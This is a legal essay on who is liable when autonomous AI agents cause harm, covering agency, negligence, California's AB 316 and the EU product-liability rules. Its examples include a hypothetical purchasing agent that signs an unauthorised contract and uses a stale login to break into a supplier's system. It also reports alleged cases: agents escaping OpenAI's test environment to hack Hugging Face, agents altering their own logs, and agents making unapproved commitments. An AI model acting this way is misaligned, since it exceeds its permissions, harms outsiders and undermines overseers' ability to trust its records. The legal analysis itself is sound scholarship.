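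The two papers disagree less than the title *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests, because Kolt does not claim that existing agency law applies to AI agents unchanged. Kolt's approach helps identify what the purchasing agent should have asked the wholesaler before signing. The objections in *Agents Aren't Agents* matter more when the wholesaler and the developer argue over who should pay. Comparing AI agents to human agents puts the seller at risk only if a court adopts the limits of actual authority without also adopting apparent authority. The wholesaler could then escape the contract by pointing to instructions that the seller never saw.

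### The two-year contract

The contract probably binds the wholesaler, although a court could accept or reject the argument from actual authority. A two-year contract serves both instructions, but it commits the wholesaler to far more spending than an ordinary order, and a careful buyer would probably have checked with a manager first. A court would ask whether such contracts are usual in the trade and whether the wholesaler had approved similar ones before.

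Apparent authority gives the seller a better argument. The wholesaler put the agent in charge of purchasing, gave it e-mail access in May and presumably paid for what it ordered. A seller who knew this could reasonably believe that the agent had authority to sign. The agent's own assurance would not be enough, because the belief has to come from something the wholesaler said or did. If all the earlier orders had been for a month's stock, the seller would find it harder to justify believing that the agent could order two years' worth.

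Once the wholesaler discovers the contract, it should object quickly. Under a separate rule in the *Restatement*, a person who knows that others mistakenly believe a deal was made on that person's behalf, and that they may act on that belief, must take reasonable steps to correct them. Otherwise, the person may be liable to anyone who justifiably relies on the deal and is harmed as a result.

The seller might also win without agency law, by arguing that the wholesaler used the agent as a tool and that E-SIGN and UETA allow contracts made this way. The wholesaler's best chance would then be to show that the seller knew, or should have known, that something was wrong, for example because the price was absurd or because the agent had mentioned that nobody at the wholesaler knew about the deal.

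On either argument, the seller does not have to show why the agent sought a two-year contract. Whether the aim was derived, accumulated or self-set affects the agent's actual authority, but it mostly doesn't matter to a seller who relies on appearances or the statutes. The wholesaler could then try to recover its losses from the developer. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims open, but Cheong and co-authors point out that providers often use their terms of service to cap what they have to pay.

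## Can developers or users say the agent's goal was unforeseeable?

The supplier whose system the purchasing agent entered in July had no contract to sue under, so it would probably sue the wholesaler, the developer or both for negligence to recover its $80,000. Each could reply that nobody would expect a purchasing agent to break into another company's computers to get a rival's prices.

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was both a factual cause of the harm and its proximate cause (close enough to the harm for liability to be fair), and that they suffered an injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that courts consider foreseeability under three of these five elements, namely duty, breach and proximate cause.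 Defendants can therefore make much the same argument three times, first to a judge on duty and then to a jury on breach and proximate cause.

### Describing the accident

Almost any accident is unforeseeable if someone describes it in enough detail. The wholesaler would say that an agent told to keep costs down decided to learn a rival's prices, guessed that a supplier held them, and tried a login everyone had forgotten. The supplier would say that an agent used a login it should not have had. Both descriptions are true, and the result may depend on which the court adopts.

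Courts usually prefer the broader description of the risk. Abungu gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Courts commonly decide proximate cause by asking whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision sent a railway engine out of control around a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger. The court still treated the injury as foreseeable.

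British courts take a similar approach to personal injuries. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion that followed. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable danger of the lamps, even though the explosion was unforeseeable. This matters for AI in England because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks outsiders like the supplier will usually have to sue in negligence.

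However, Abungu notes that a claim under American law can still fail if an unexpected chain of events led to the harm, and that two courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same AI accident.

A self-set goal is part of how the harm happens. The supplier suffered unauthorised access to its system and a financial loss, which are familiar risks of leaving logins unsecured, whatever goal the agent used them for. The novelty of the goal matters more when it leads to a different kind of harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. A business that runs a coding agent should expect faulty code but might not expect defamation. In that case, though, the operator had told the agent to blog and did not review the post before publication, which makes a harmful post much less surprising.

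### Did anyone owe the supplier a duty?

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), the best-known American case on duty of care, a railway guard accidentally knocked down a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, as part of proximate cause.

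American courts are still divided over whether foreseeability should help decide if a defendant owed a duty of care. According to Abungu, Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it at that stage, while Oregon in effect presumes that harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty, but strong policy reasons can override it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case. In a state like New York, a developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated the agent's particular goal, and a judge who agreed would dismiss the claim before a jury saw any of the agent's logs. Kentucky gave up a similar approach largely because its judges were dismissing too many claims this way.

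The supplier has a more basic problem because it lost only money. Courts protect people's bodies and property more readily than their finances, and often refuse to recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss. The supplier's claim may therefore fail at the duty stage for a reason unrelated to AI. If the agent had destroyed the supplier's files, the supplier could at least have tried to argue that its property was damaged.

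If a court did recognise a duty, it would probably impose it more readily on the wholesaler than on the developer. The wholesaler held a login to the supplier's system and knew, or could easily have found out, whose system it was, while the developer may never have heard of the supplier.

This division of knowledge also affects what each defendant could foresee. The developer knows more about how its models behave when given a target, but it doesn't know which logins its customers leave in their files. The wholesaler knows about the logins but may have little idea what the model will do with them. Each could truthfully say that it lacked information the other had, but a court could answer that the developer should have warned its customers and that the wholesaler should have asked.

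### Careless by the session or by the month?

To decide whether a defendant breached its duty, a jury considers how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, and what precautions were available. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) that weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss. In that case, which also involved a lack of supervision, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand used the formula to ask whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard.

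Suppose each session of the purchasing agent carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an $80,000 loss like the supplier's. The expected loss per session is then $80. If having a person check a session costs $100, the check costs more than it saves, and the wholesaler was not careless to skip it.

Now suppose a person could review the agent's files and permissions once a month for $500. The agent runs about 83 sessions a month. The chance of at least one such harm in *n* sessions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 8% for 83 sessions. The expected loss is about $6,400 a month, so the wholesaler was careless to skip the review if it would have caught the problem.

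| Precaution | Cost | Chance of the harm in that period | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one session | $100 | 0.1% | $80 |
| Review one month, about 83 sessions | $500 | About 8% | About $6,400 |
| Check every session for six months | $50,000 | About 39% | About $31,500 |

The agent and the risk are the same in every row, so whether the wholesaler was at fault depends on the unit of time. But a longer period does not automatically count against the wholesaler, since checking all 500 sessions would still cost more than it saves. The monthly review is worthwhile because one person can look through a month's notes and logins in a single sitting. The claimant usually proposes the precaution that the defendant should have taken, so the supplier would propose the monthly review and the wholesaler would cite the cost of watching every session.

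At these prices, the review would pay for itself even if it prevented only about one in 13 of the losses. The finding that the single-session check isn't worthwhile is much less secure, because the check becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds 1 in 800.

The risk also probably changed over time. The agent had no stored logins until May, so it could not have used one to break in before then. If the whole risk fell in the last two months, which had about a third of the sessions, the risk per session in those months was three times the six-month average. The expected loss was then about $240 per session, so even the $100 check was worth making. A court that relied on the six-month average would miss this, and it would be misled in the same way in most cases where an agent's access or memory grows as it works.

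A developer can spread the cost of a precaution over many customers. If a developer with 1,000 customers could make unused logins expire automatically for $50,000, the change would cost $50 per customer. That is cheaper than any check the wholesaler could make by itself.

All these figures depend on a probability that nobody knows. The misconduct rates from July's hacking exercises are weak evidence about ordinary purchasing. Courts also try to consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. A wholesaler that handed over its logins in May 2026 could not have read about the Hugging Face break-in, which happened two months later, but one that did so in May 2027 could have. The developer might have learned of the risk before either wholesaler, from its own tests.

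### Would the precaution have worked, and did the agent break the chain?

The supplier must then show that its proposed precaution would have prevented this break-in. A review at the end of June could have found a login that nobody needed, though not an aim that the agent adopted in July.

Even so, some uncertainty would remain, because the agent might have found another way in. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares such problems with medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Courts have developed ways to handle those cases, which Herbosch thinks they could extend to AI.

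A defendant can also admit carelessness but argue that a later event was the real cause of the harm. Abungu finds an early discussion of this idea in *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), in which Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a market. Two people in turn threw it away from themselves, and it exploded in Scott's face. The court held Shepherd liable because the others had done what frightened people could be expected to do. A stranger's deliberate wrong is more likely to break the chain of causation, unless the defendant was careless precisely because they failed to guard against that wrong. For example, someone who promises to lock a shop and forgets would probably still be partly responsible for a burglary.

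Abungu cites Benhamou and Ferland, who argue that an AI system's unforeseeable actions often break the chain of causation between a human error and the harm. Chinen similarly argues that once a system has developed by itself, it may be impossible to say whose fault caused an injury.

This argument has two good answers in the purchasing case. First, the law treats the agent as the wholesaler's tool, not as a stranger. Second, the wholesaler used the agent because it would choose its own steps without asking. The risk of a bad choice is the main reason to supervise the agent, so a bad choice is a poor excuse for failing to supervise it.

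### What California's AB 316 rules out

AB 316, a 2025 California statute, stops defendants from simply blaming the AI. It became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code on 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office presented it as a way to ensure accountability when AI causes harm in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

The California Civil Code bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This covers both the developer and the wholesaler. They may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and offer evidence that somebody else was partly at fault.

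In the purchasing case, these rules would probably work as follows:

| What the wholesaler or developer might argue | Still open under AB 316? |
|---|---|
| The agent did this by itself, so we are not responsible | No |
| The agent's choice of goal broke the chain of causation | Probably not, if autonomy is the only reason given |
| A reasonable business would not have expected this kind of harm | Yes |
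| A monthly review would not have prevented the break-in | Yes |
| The supplier should have cancelled the old login | Yes |

The statute does not make anyone liable. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, existing law already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and a claimant still has to prove that a lack of care caused the injury. The analysis also shows that the definition of AI covers systems with "explicit or implicit" objectives, so a defendant could not avoid the rule by pointing out that nobody gave the agent its goal.

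Cases will be difficult when a defendant uses the agent's autonomy as evidence. The developer might say, "We could not have foreseen the break-in, because the agent came up with the idea itself." The statute allows arguments about foreseeability, but this one relies on the agent's autonomy, which is no defence under the statute. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify how it affected other defences and evidence, but the final wording does not specify when a foreseeability argument becomes a barred autonomy defence. A sensible reading would let the developer use the agent's independence to show what the developer could reasonably have expected, and then let the supplier reply that independent agents are known to do surprising things.

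On that reading, AB 316 changes less than it first appears. Few courts would have accepted "the AI did it" as a complete answer, since software cannot be a defendant. The statute's main effect may be on intervening cause, where the argument from autonomy had some academic support. Yao welcomes the statute for rejecting autonomy as an excuse but points out that it does not tell courts how to divide responsibility between a user and a developer.

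### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California is also asking a court to decide what a developer should have foreseen. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI decided to test models it knew were dangerous and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

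In support, Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is hard to tell how serious those incidents were, partly because, he says, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them. None of these allegations has yet been proved in court.

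The complaint also states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with the claim that the attack was foreseeable if foreseeability concerns the kind of harm. OpenAI may have been unable to predict that its agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a marker, but Bonta argues that it should have expected highly capable hacking agents, with few safeguards and a leaky test environment, to attack somebody.

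*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI's public reply does not say that the attack was unforeseeable, and if every major lab has identified the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Pointing to other labs may help OpenAI argue that it behaved no worse than its competitors, but Abungu notes that courts can find a whole industry's usual practice careless.

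The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance broadly means unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Bonta therefore does not have to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care, or what the break-in cost the company. The remedies also differ from those for negligence. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants an order against the unfair practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, although the court might count misleading statements to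 customers separately. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more than a penalty of that size.

The case could still influence later negligence claims. A judge may have to decide whether a developer can foresee an attack without foreseeing its target or motive, and whether it was reasonable to test such models without their usual safeguards. The evidence could show what OpenAI knew before July, which would help later claimants prove that a developer should have expected such behaviour. The parties might settle before any of this happens.

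The case may do little to clarify AB 316. The statute applies when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the people of California. OpenAI could argue that the harm was to Hugging Face, not the public, though Bonta would reply that OpenAI put everyone who relies on connected computers at risk.

### Should courts change the test?

Many scholars who write about AI liability want to keep negligence law but disagree about how far to adapt it. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends it, with qualifications, as the most general and flexible kind of claim available. AI models face little regulation before their release, so for now much of their governance depends on tort law.

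Herbosch would change the law the least. He uses economic analysis to ask which liability rules would benefit society most, and concludes that AI agents largely resemble traditional products. He expects distinctive problems mainly with very complex systems and with systems that largely benefit people other than their developers or users. According to Abungu, Herbosch thinks a court can find a developer or user negligent as long as the category of harm was foreseeable.

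This proposal is the easiest to adopt because it is close to what courts already do. It also covers financial losses like the supplier's, because Herbosch looks beyond physical injuries. But he wrote in 2025 about systems that perform specific tasks. The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face organised themselves and went far outside their task, so comparisons with ordinary products may be less useful for them.

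Abungu proposes a larger change, but only for personal injury claims against developers. He argues that developers did not have to build unpredictable systems. Engineers simplify a problem by deciding what to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine, for instance, considers how to turn water and beans into coffee but not where the beans come from. Similarly, AI developers choose complex neural networks for their performance, and often train them by specifying a reward and letting the model find its own way to earn it. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and thinks it would be unfair to let developers use the resulting unpredictability as a defense.

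He therefore argues that judges in states like New York should treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when they decide whether there was a duty of care. In his example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The patient's family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted that particular mistake. They would still have to persuade a jury that the developer had been careless and that the death was closely enough connected to that carelessness.

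One objection is that the alternatives may not be realistic. Abungu mentions simpler and more transparent designs, such as decision trees and rule-based programs, but these could not negotiate with suppliers or read e-mail as the purchasing agent does. The developer may have had to choose between selling an unpredictable agent and selling none. Abungu comes close to accepting this when he says that the risks of these design choices are inseparable from their benefits. If so, his argument may better support making developers pay without proof of fault than changing what counts as foreseeable.

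Esper and Keating raise a different objection to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harms will not make people more careful, because people cannot take precautions against such harms. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability later, and that developers might respond with general precautions, such as more transparent models. That seems right for developers, who can add safeguards without knowing which goal an agent will adopt. But his proposal would not help the supplier, because it excludes purely financial losses.

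### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao thinks that foreseeability at this general level can establish a duty of care but cannot tell a court how to divide the blame. He proposes a Reasonable Agent Standard, which judges an agent by whether its design includes four safeguards:

- **Confirmation.** The agent describes any high-risk action and gets a person's approval first. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect outsiders or have significant financial or legal consequences.
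- **Transparency.** The agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is when someone may rely on its advice.
- **Regular checks.** The agent periodically confirms that it is still working towards what the user asked for.
- **Secure logs.** The developer or deployer keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Yao illustrates the need for confirmation with a reported case from March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers that he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. A spending limit or a request for approval would have prevented the problem, even if the developer had not foreseen that the agent might buy a sponsorship.

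The same is true of the two-year contract in the purchasing case, which an approval rule for long commitments would have caught. Requiring approval also costs much less than checking every session. If the agent requested approval five times a month and each request took $100 of somebody's time, the monthly cost would be $500, the same as the monthly review, and the person would see the risky action before it happened.

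The break-in is harder to prevent this way, because the wholesaler had supplied the login and software looking for high-risk actions might have treated its use as routine. Yao also accepts that people may get used to approving requests without reading them, and that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or the way people use agents.

Yao proposes a rule for distinguishing a bad method from a new goal. A court would look in the logs for a goal that a person gave the agent, and for a chain of stated subgoals and actions connecting it to the harmful step. If there is a chain, the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end. Yao compares the user in this case to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would fall instead on the developer or deployer that failed to limit what the agent could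 do. If there is no chain, the agent substituted a goal of its own, and Yao would hold the developer liable for a defective product even without proof of carelessness.

Under this rule, the break-in was probably a means, because learning a rival's prices could help the wholesaler bargain to keep costs down. Yao's comparison with a contractor would help the wholesaler little, since it both deployed and used the agent and had given it the login. The wholesaler would be in a better position if the logs showed no connection between the prices and its instructions, because the developer would then be the main defendant.

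The rule's weakness is that the agent may write the chain itself. A capable model can describe almost any action as a step towards "keep costs down", and some of the agents METR investigated had altered their own records. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whichever company controlled incomplete or altered logs. That would deter companies from hiding evidence, but it would not help a court determine whether the agent's stated reason was the real one.

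## Can a company be liable without fault when an agent's goals change after sale?

Product liability is a form of strict liability that lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, even if the maker took reasonable care. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, sets the European Union's rules, which each member state must write into its own law. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large may expect, or than the law requires. Courts look at safety, not at how well the product does its job, so an agent that regularly overpays for stock may be a bad purchase without being defective. American courts look for a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design or an inadequate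 warning, and in design cases they often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

These tests developed around goods that leave the factory finished. If a van's brakes are sound at sale and wear out three years later, the manufacturer usually owes nothing. The purchasing agent had no stored logins until May and showed no sign of seeking a rival's prices until July. Like the manufacturer of Matthias's lift, its developer could therefore say that the product was safe when sold and became dangerous through later use, in this case six months of work for the wholesaler.

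### Who counts as the maker?

The previous European rules dated from 1985 and left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly defines software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. The directive applies whether the software runs on the customer's computer or over the internet, so a developer that rents out an agent by the month cannot avoid the directive by calling the agent a service. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

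The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has it made, or puts their own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell an agent under their own brand. If a defective component made the agent defective, the component's manufacturer, which could be the company behind the language model, can be liable too. An injured person may claim the whole loss from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer. None of these businesses can use its terms of service to limit its liability to an injured person.

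The wholesaler only used the agent, so it is not on this list. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the agent for its own use.

### A defect that appears after the sale

A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The developer makes this argument about the January agent, but it is unlikely to succeed because the exemption does not cover defects caused by software within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, as nearly every developer of a commercial agent can. The preamble lists machine-learning algorithms among the possible causes of a later defect.

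A claimant can also argue that the defect was there from the start. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a company that gives its product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for harm that behaviour causes. On this reasoning, the developer sold a defective agent in January if the agent's design allowed it to start using other people's logins in July. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and an unexpected act is not automatically a defect. The claimant still has to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

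The directive does not settle whether a danger arising from an agent's persistent memory is attributable to the software. Since it does not treat information as a product, the developer might argue that the danger came from the agent's notes about the wholesaler's business and not from the software. The claimant could reply that the developer's software wrote the notes, selected which ones to read and acted on them. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because the rule on learning also covers an ability to "acquire new features" and applies however the product stores what it learns.

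Sometimes a product changes so much that the law treats it as a new one. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a change counts as a "substantial modification" if it meets both of these conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

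According to the preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can have this effect. The modified product then counts as reaching the market when the change happens, which restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. A company that makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. The wholesaler probably would not become a manufacturer by giving the agent two instructions and some logins, because the developer meant customers to use it this way.

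The developer also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The preamble applies this test to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that keeps updating an agent cannot rely only on what people knew at the time of sale. After the July 2026 break-ins, it would be hard to argue that the tendency to misuse logins was undiscoverable. The defence concerns the defect and not the particular goal, so it doesn't matter that nobody could have predicted an interest in a rival's prices.

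### Proving what went wrong

The rules on evidence matter most when months of notes lie behind an accident. Suppose a family asks a home agent to keep the heating bill down. Over the winter it notes that nobody complains about cold nights, and in February it switches off the boiler during a hard frost. A pipe bursts, and the children's grandmother becomes seriously ill from the cold. Under the European Union directive, her claim against the developer might go like this:

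1. She presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also does so if the developer broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for example by leaving out logs that the law required.
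3. If the developer discloses everything but the records are too complex for her to prove her case, she need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her illness. The court then presumes whichever of these she could not otherwise prove.
4. The developer may produce evidence to rebut any of these presumptions.

The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works, or even why it makes her case difficult. A court may order the developer to present its evidence in an understandable form, which could require a new document compiled from the logs. Claimants are considerably better off than in negligence, where they may lose if they cannot explain the agent's choice. These rules help little if the agent condensed its notes and nobody kept the originals, unless a safety rule required the developer to keep them.

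### Why the supplier's $80,000 is not covered

The supplier cannot claim under the directive, because it compensates only natural persons and the supplier is presumably a company. A sole trader's claim would also fail, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The grandmother's illness | Yes, including any medically recognised psychological harm |
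| The family's flooded kitchen | Yes |
| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| Business files that the purchasing agent deletes | No, because they are professional data |
| Prices that the agent copies from the supplier's system | No, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| The supplier's $80,000 | No |
| The wholesaler's losses on the two-year contract | No |

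These exclusions matter for AI agents because many of them do office work and handle money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their bank logins. The directive would allow a claim if an agent flooded a kitchen but not if it emptied a savings account, even though the second may do more harm. The account holder would need a claim in contract or negligence, or under banking rules.

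The supplier would do no better in the United States, where product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss, or in the UK, where the strict liability statute does not apply to pure software.

### A late start in much of Europe

The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old rules covered only products from before that date, so neither would have applied to a product released on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". If the wholesaler's developer supplied the agent in January 2026, the old rules apply unless later learning or an update changed the agent so substantially that it counts as a new product.

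Member states had to change their own laws by the same date. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Seven more had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's new law then took effect on 9 December, according to Hesse's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

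The delay matters because a person generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that their country has not adopted. Until the country adopts it, courts there have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. National laws may also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes the defence for undiscoverable defects while Germany keeps it, and that Finland and Sweden have both proposed wording that might make the presumptions easier to obtain.

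### What Europe gave up

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people who sue over somebody's fault, without changing strict liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did.

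Such claims can cover parties and losses that product liability leaves out, including companies and, in some countries, purely financial loss. They can also be brought against a deployer such as the wholesaler. In a country whose law already protects against financial loss, the supplier might have used the presumption to link the wholesaler's failure to remove the old login to the agent's decision to use it. The proposal would not have created a right to compensation where national law had none.

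Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, who called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

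Van Sparrentak's point about testing identifies a gap. A manufacturer is not liable under the Product Liability Directive if it never put the product on the market or into service, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive anyway, because it is a company. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says several members of the Parliament worry that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected from such experiments. A regulator may be able to fine a developer under the AI Act, but a fine does not compensate the victim.

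### Is software a product in the United States?

American law has no equivalent of the European definition, so courts must decide whether software is a product. The best-known case about a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. A Character.AI chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to do it. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Garcia argued that the companies should be strictly liable for failing to prevent harm to minors from foreseeable use of their products.

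In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) compares this with the lawsuits over social media addiction. The companies there argued that they provided services, while the claimants objected to design features such as endless scrolling and missing parental controls.

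The distinction should be easier to apply when an agent does harm through its actions. Entering a supplier's system is not an idea or an expression, and a claimant could point to missing features, such as logins that expire or a request for approval. It would be harder to apply if the agent did harm through what it wrote, for example by misleading a seller about its budget.

*Garcia* did not go to trial. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle it and several similar cases, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen it. Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case, and other courts don't have to follow it. Conway also did not decide whether the app was defective, or who is responsible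 for a product that changes after sale.

### The case for making developers pay regardless of care

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed going further than product liability by having American law treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would pay for the harm even if its product had no defect and nobody could have made it safer.

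The economic argument for liability without fault is that negligence law gives developers too little reason to reduce risks that a court cannot easily assess. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers and takes every precaution that a court would expect. Each customer's agent still has a 2% chance per year of costing an outsider $80,000, so the expected harm is $1.6 million a year. Under negligence, the developer pays none of it. If $500,000 a year of safety research would halve the risk, it would prevent $800,000 of harm a year, but it would save the developer money only if the developer had to pay for that harm. A court could in theory find the developer careless for not doing the research, but the claimant would have to prove what the research would have discovered.

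Strict liability also affects how many people use the agent. The developer would have to recover about $1,600 per customer, so a business that gained less than that from the agent would stop using it. Critics say this hinders innovation. The lost use is justified if the agent does more harm than good in that business, but strict liability can discourage useful products if many of the benefits go to people who don't pay for them. The developer would then have to pay for all the harm while being paid for only part of the benefit.

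Insurance is a harder problem because the 1,000 agents probably run on the same model, so they could all fail together. If they failed independently, an insurer could expect about 20 losses a year and would almost always see fewer than 35. Even 35 losses would cost only $2.8 million. If instead one faulty update makes all of them misbehave in one year out of 50, the average annual loss is the same, but the bill in that year is $80 million. Insurers also have little experience from which to estimate the chance of such a failure. For disasters too large for any developer to pay for, Weil suggests adding punitive damages in smaller cases that nearly became disasters, so that the developer bears the cost of the risk before a disaster happens.

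Developers also object to paying for their customers' mistakes. The wholesaler left an old login among the agent's files, and may take less care if someone else always pays. The European directive partly addresses this by taking reasonably foreseeable misuse into account when deciding whether a product is defective. If it is, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, although the injured person's own fault can. The developer may then try to recover a share from the careless customer under national law. This protects the victim first but leaves the developer to bring a second lawsuit.

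Weil's comparison with explosives fits some kinds of AI work better than others. American courts usually reserve liability without fault for uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. Testing powerful hacking agents without their usual safeguards may qualify, but using an agent to buy inventory for a wholesaler probably does not.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The White House has also supported liability, but has not asked for stricter law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

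Existing law often does not make an agent's creators liable. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The supplier in the purchasing case has a similar problem in civil law. If it cannot use product liability and a court finds no duty to prevent financial loss, the threat of its lawsuit will not deter anyone. The administration has not relied on lawsuits alone. In October its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm.

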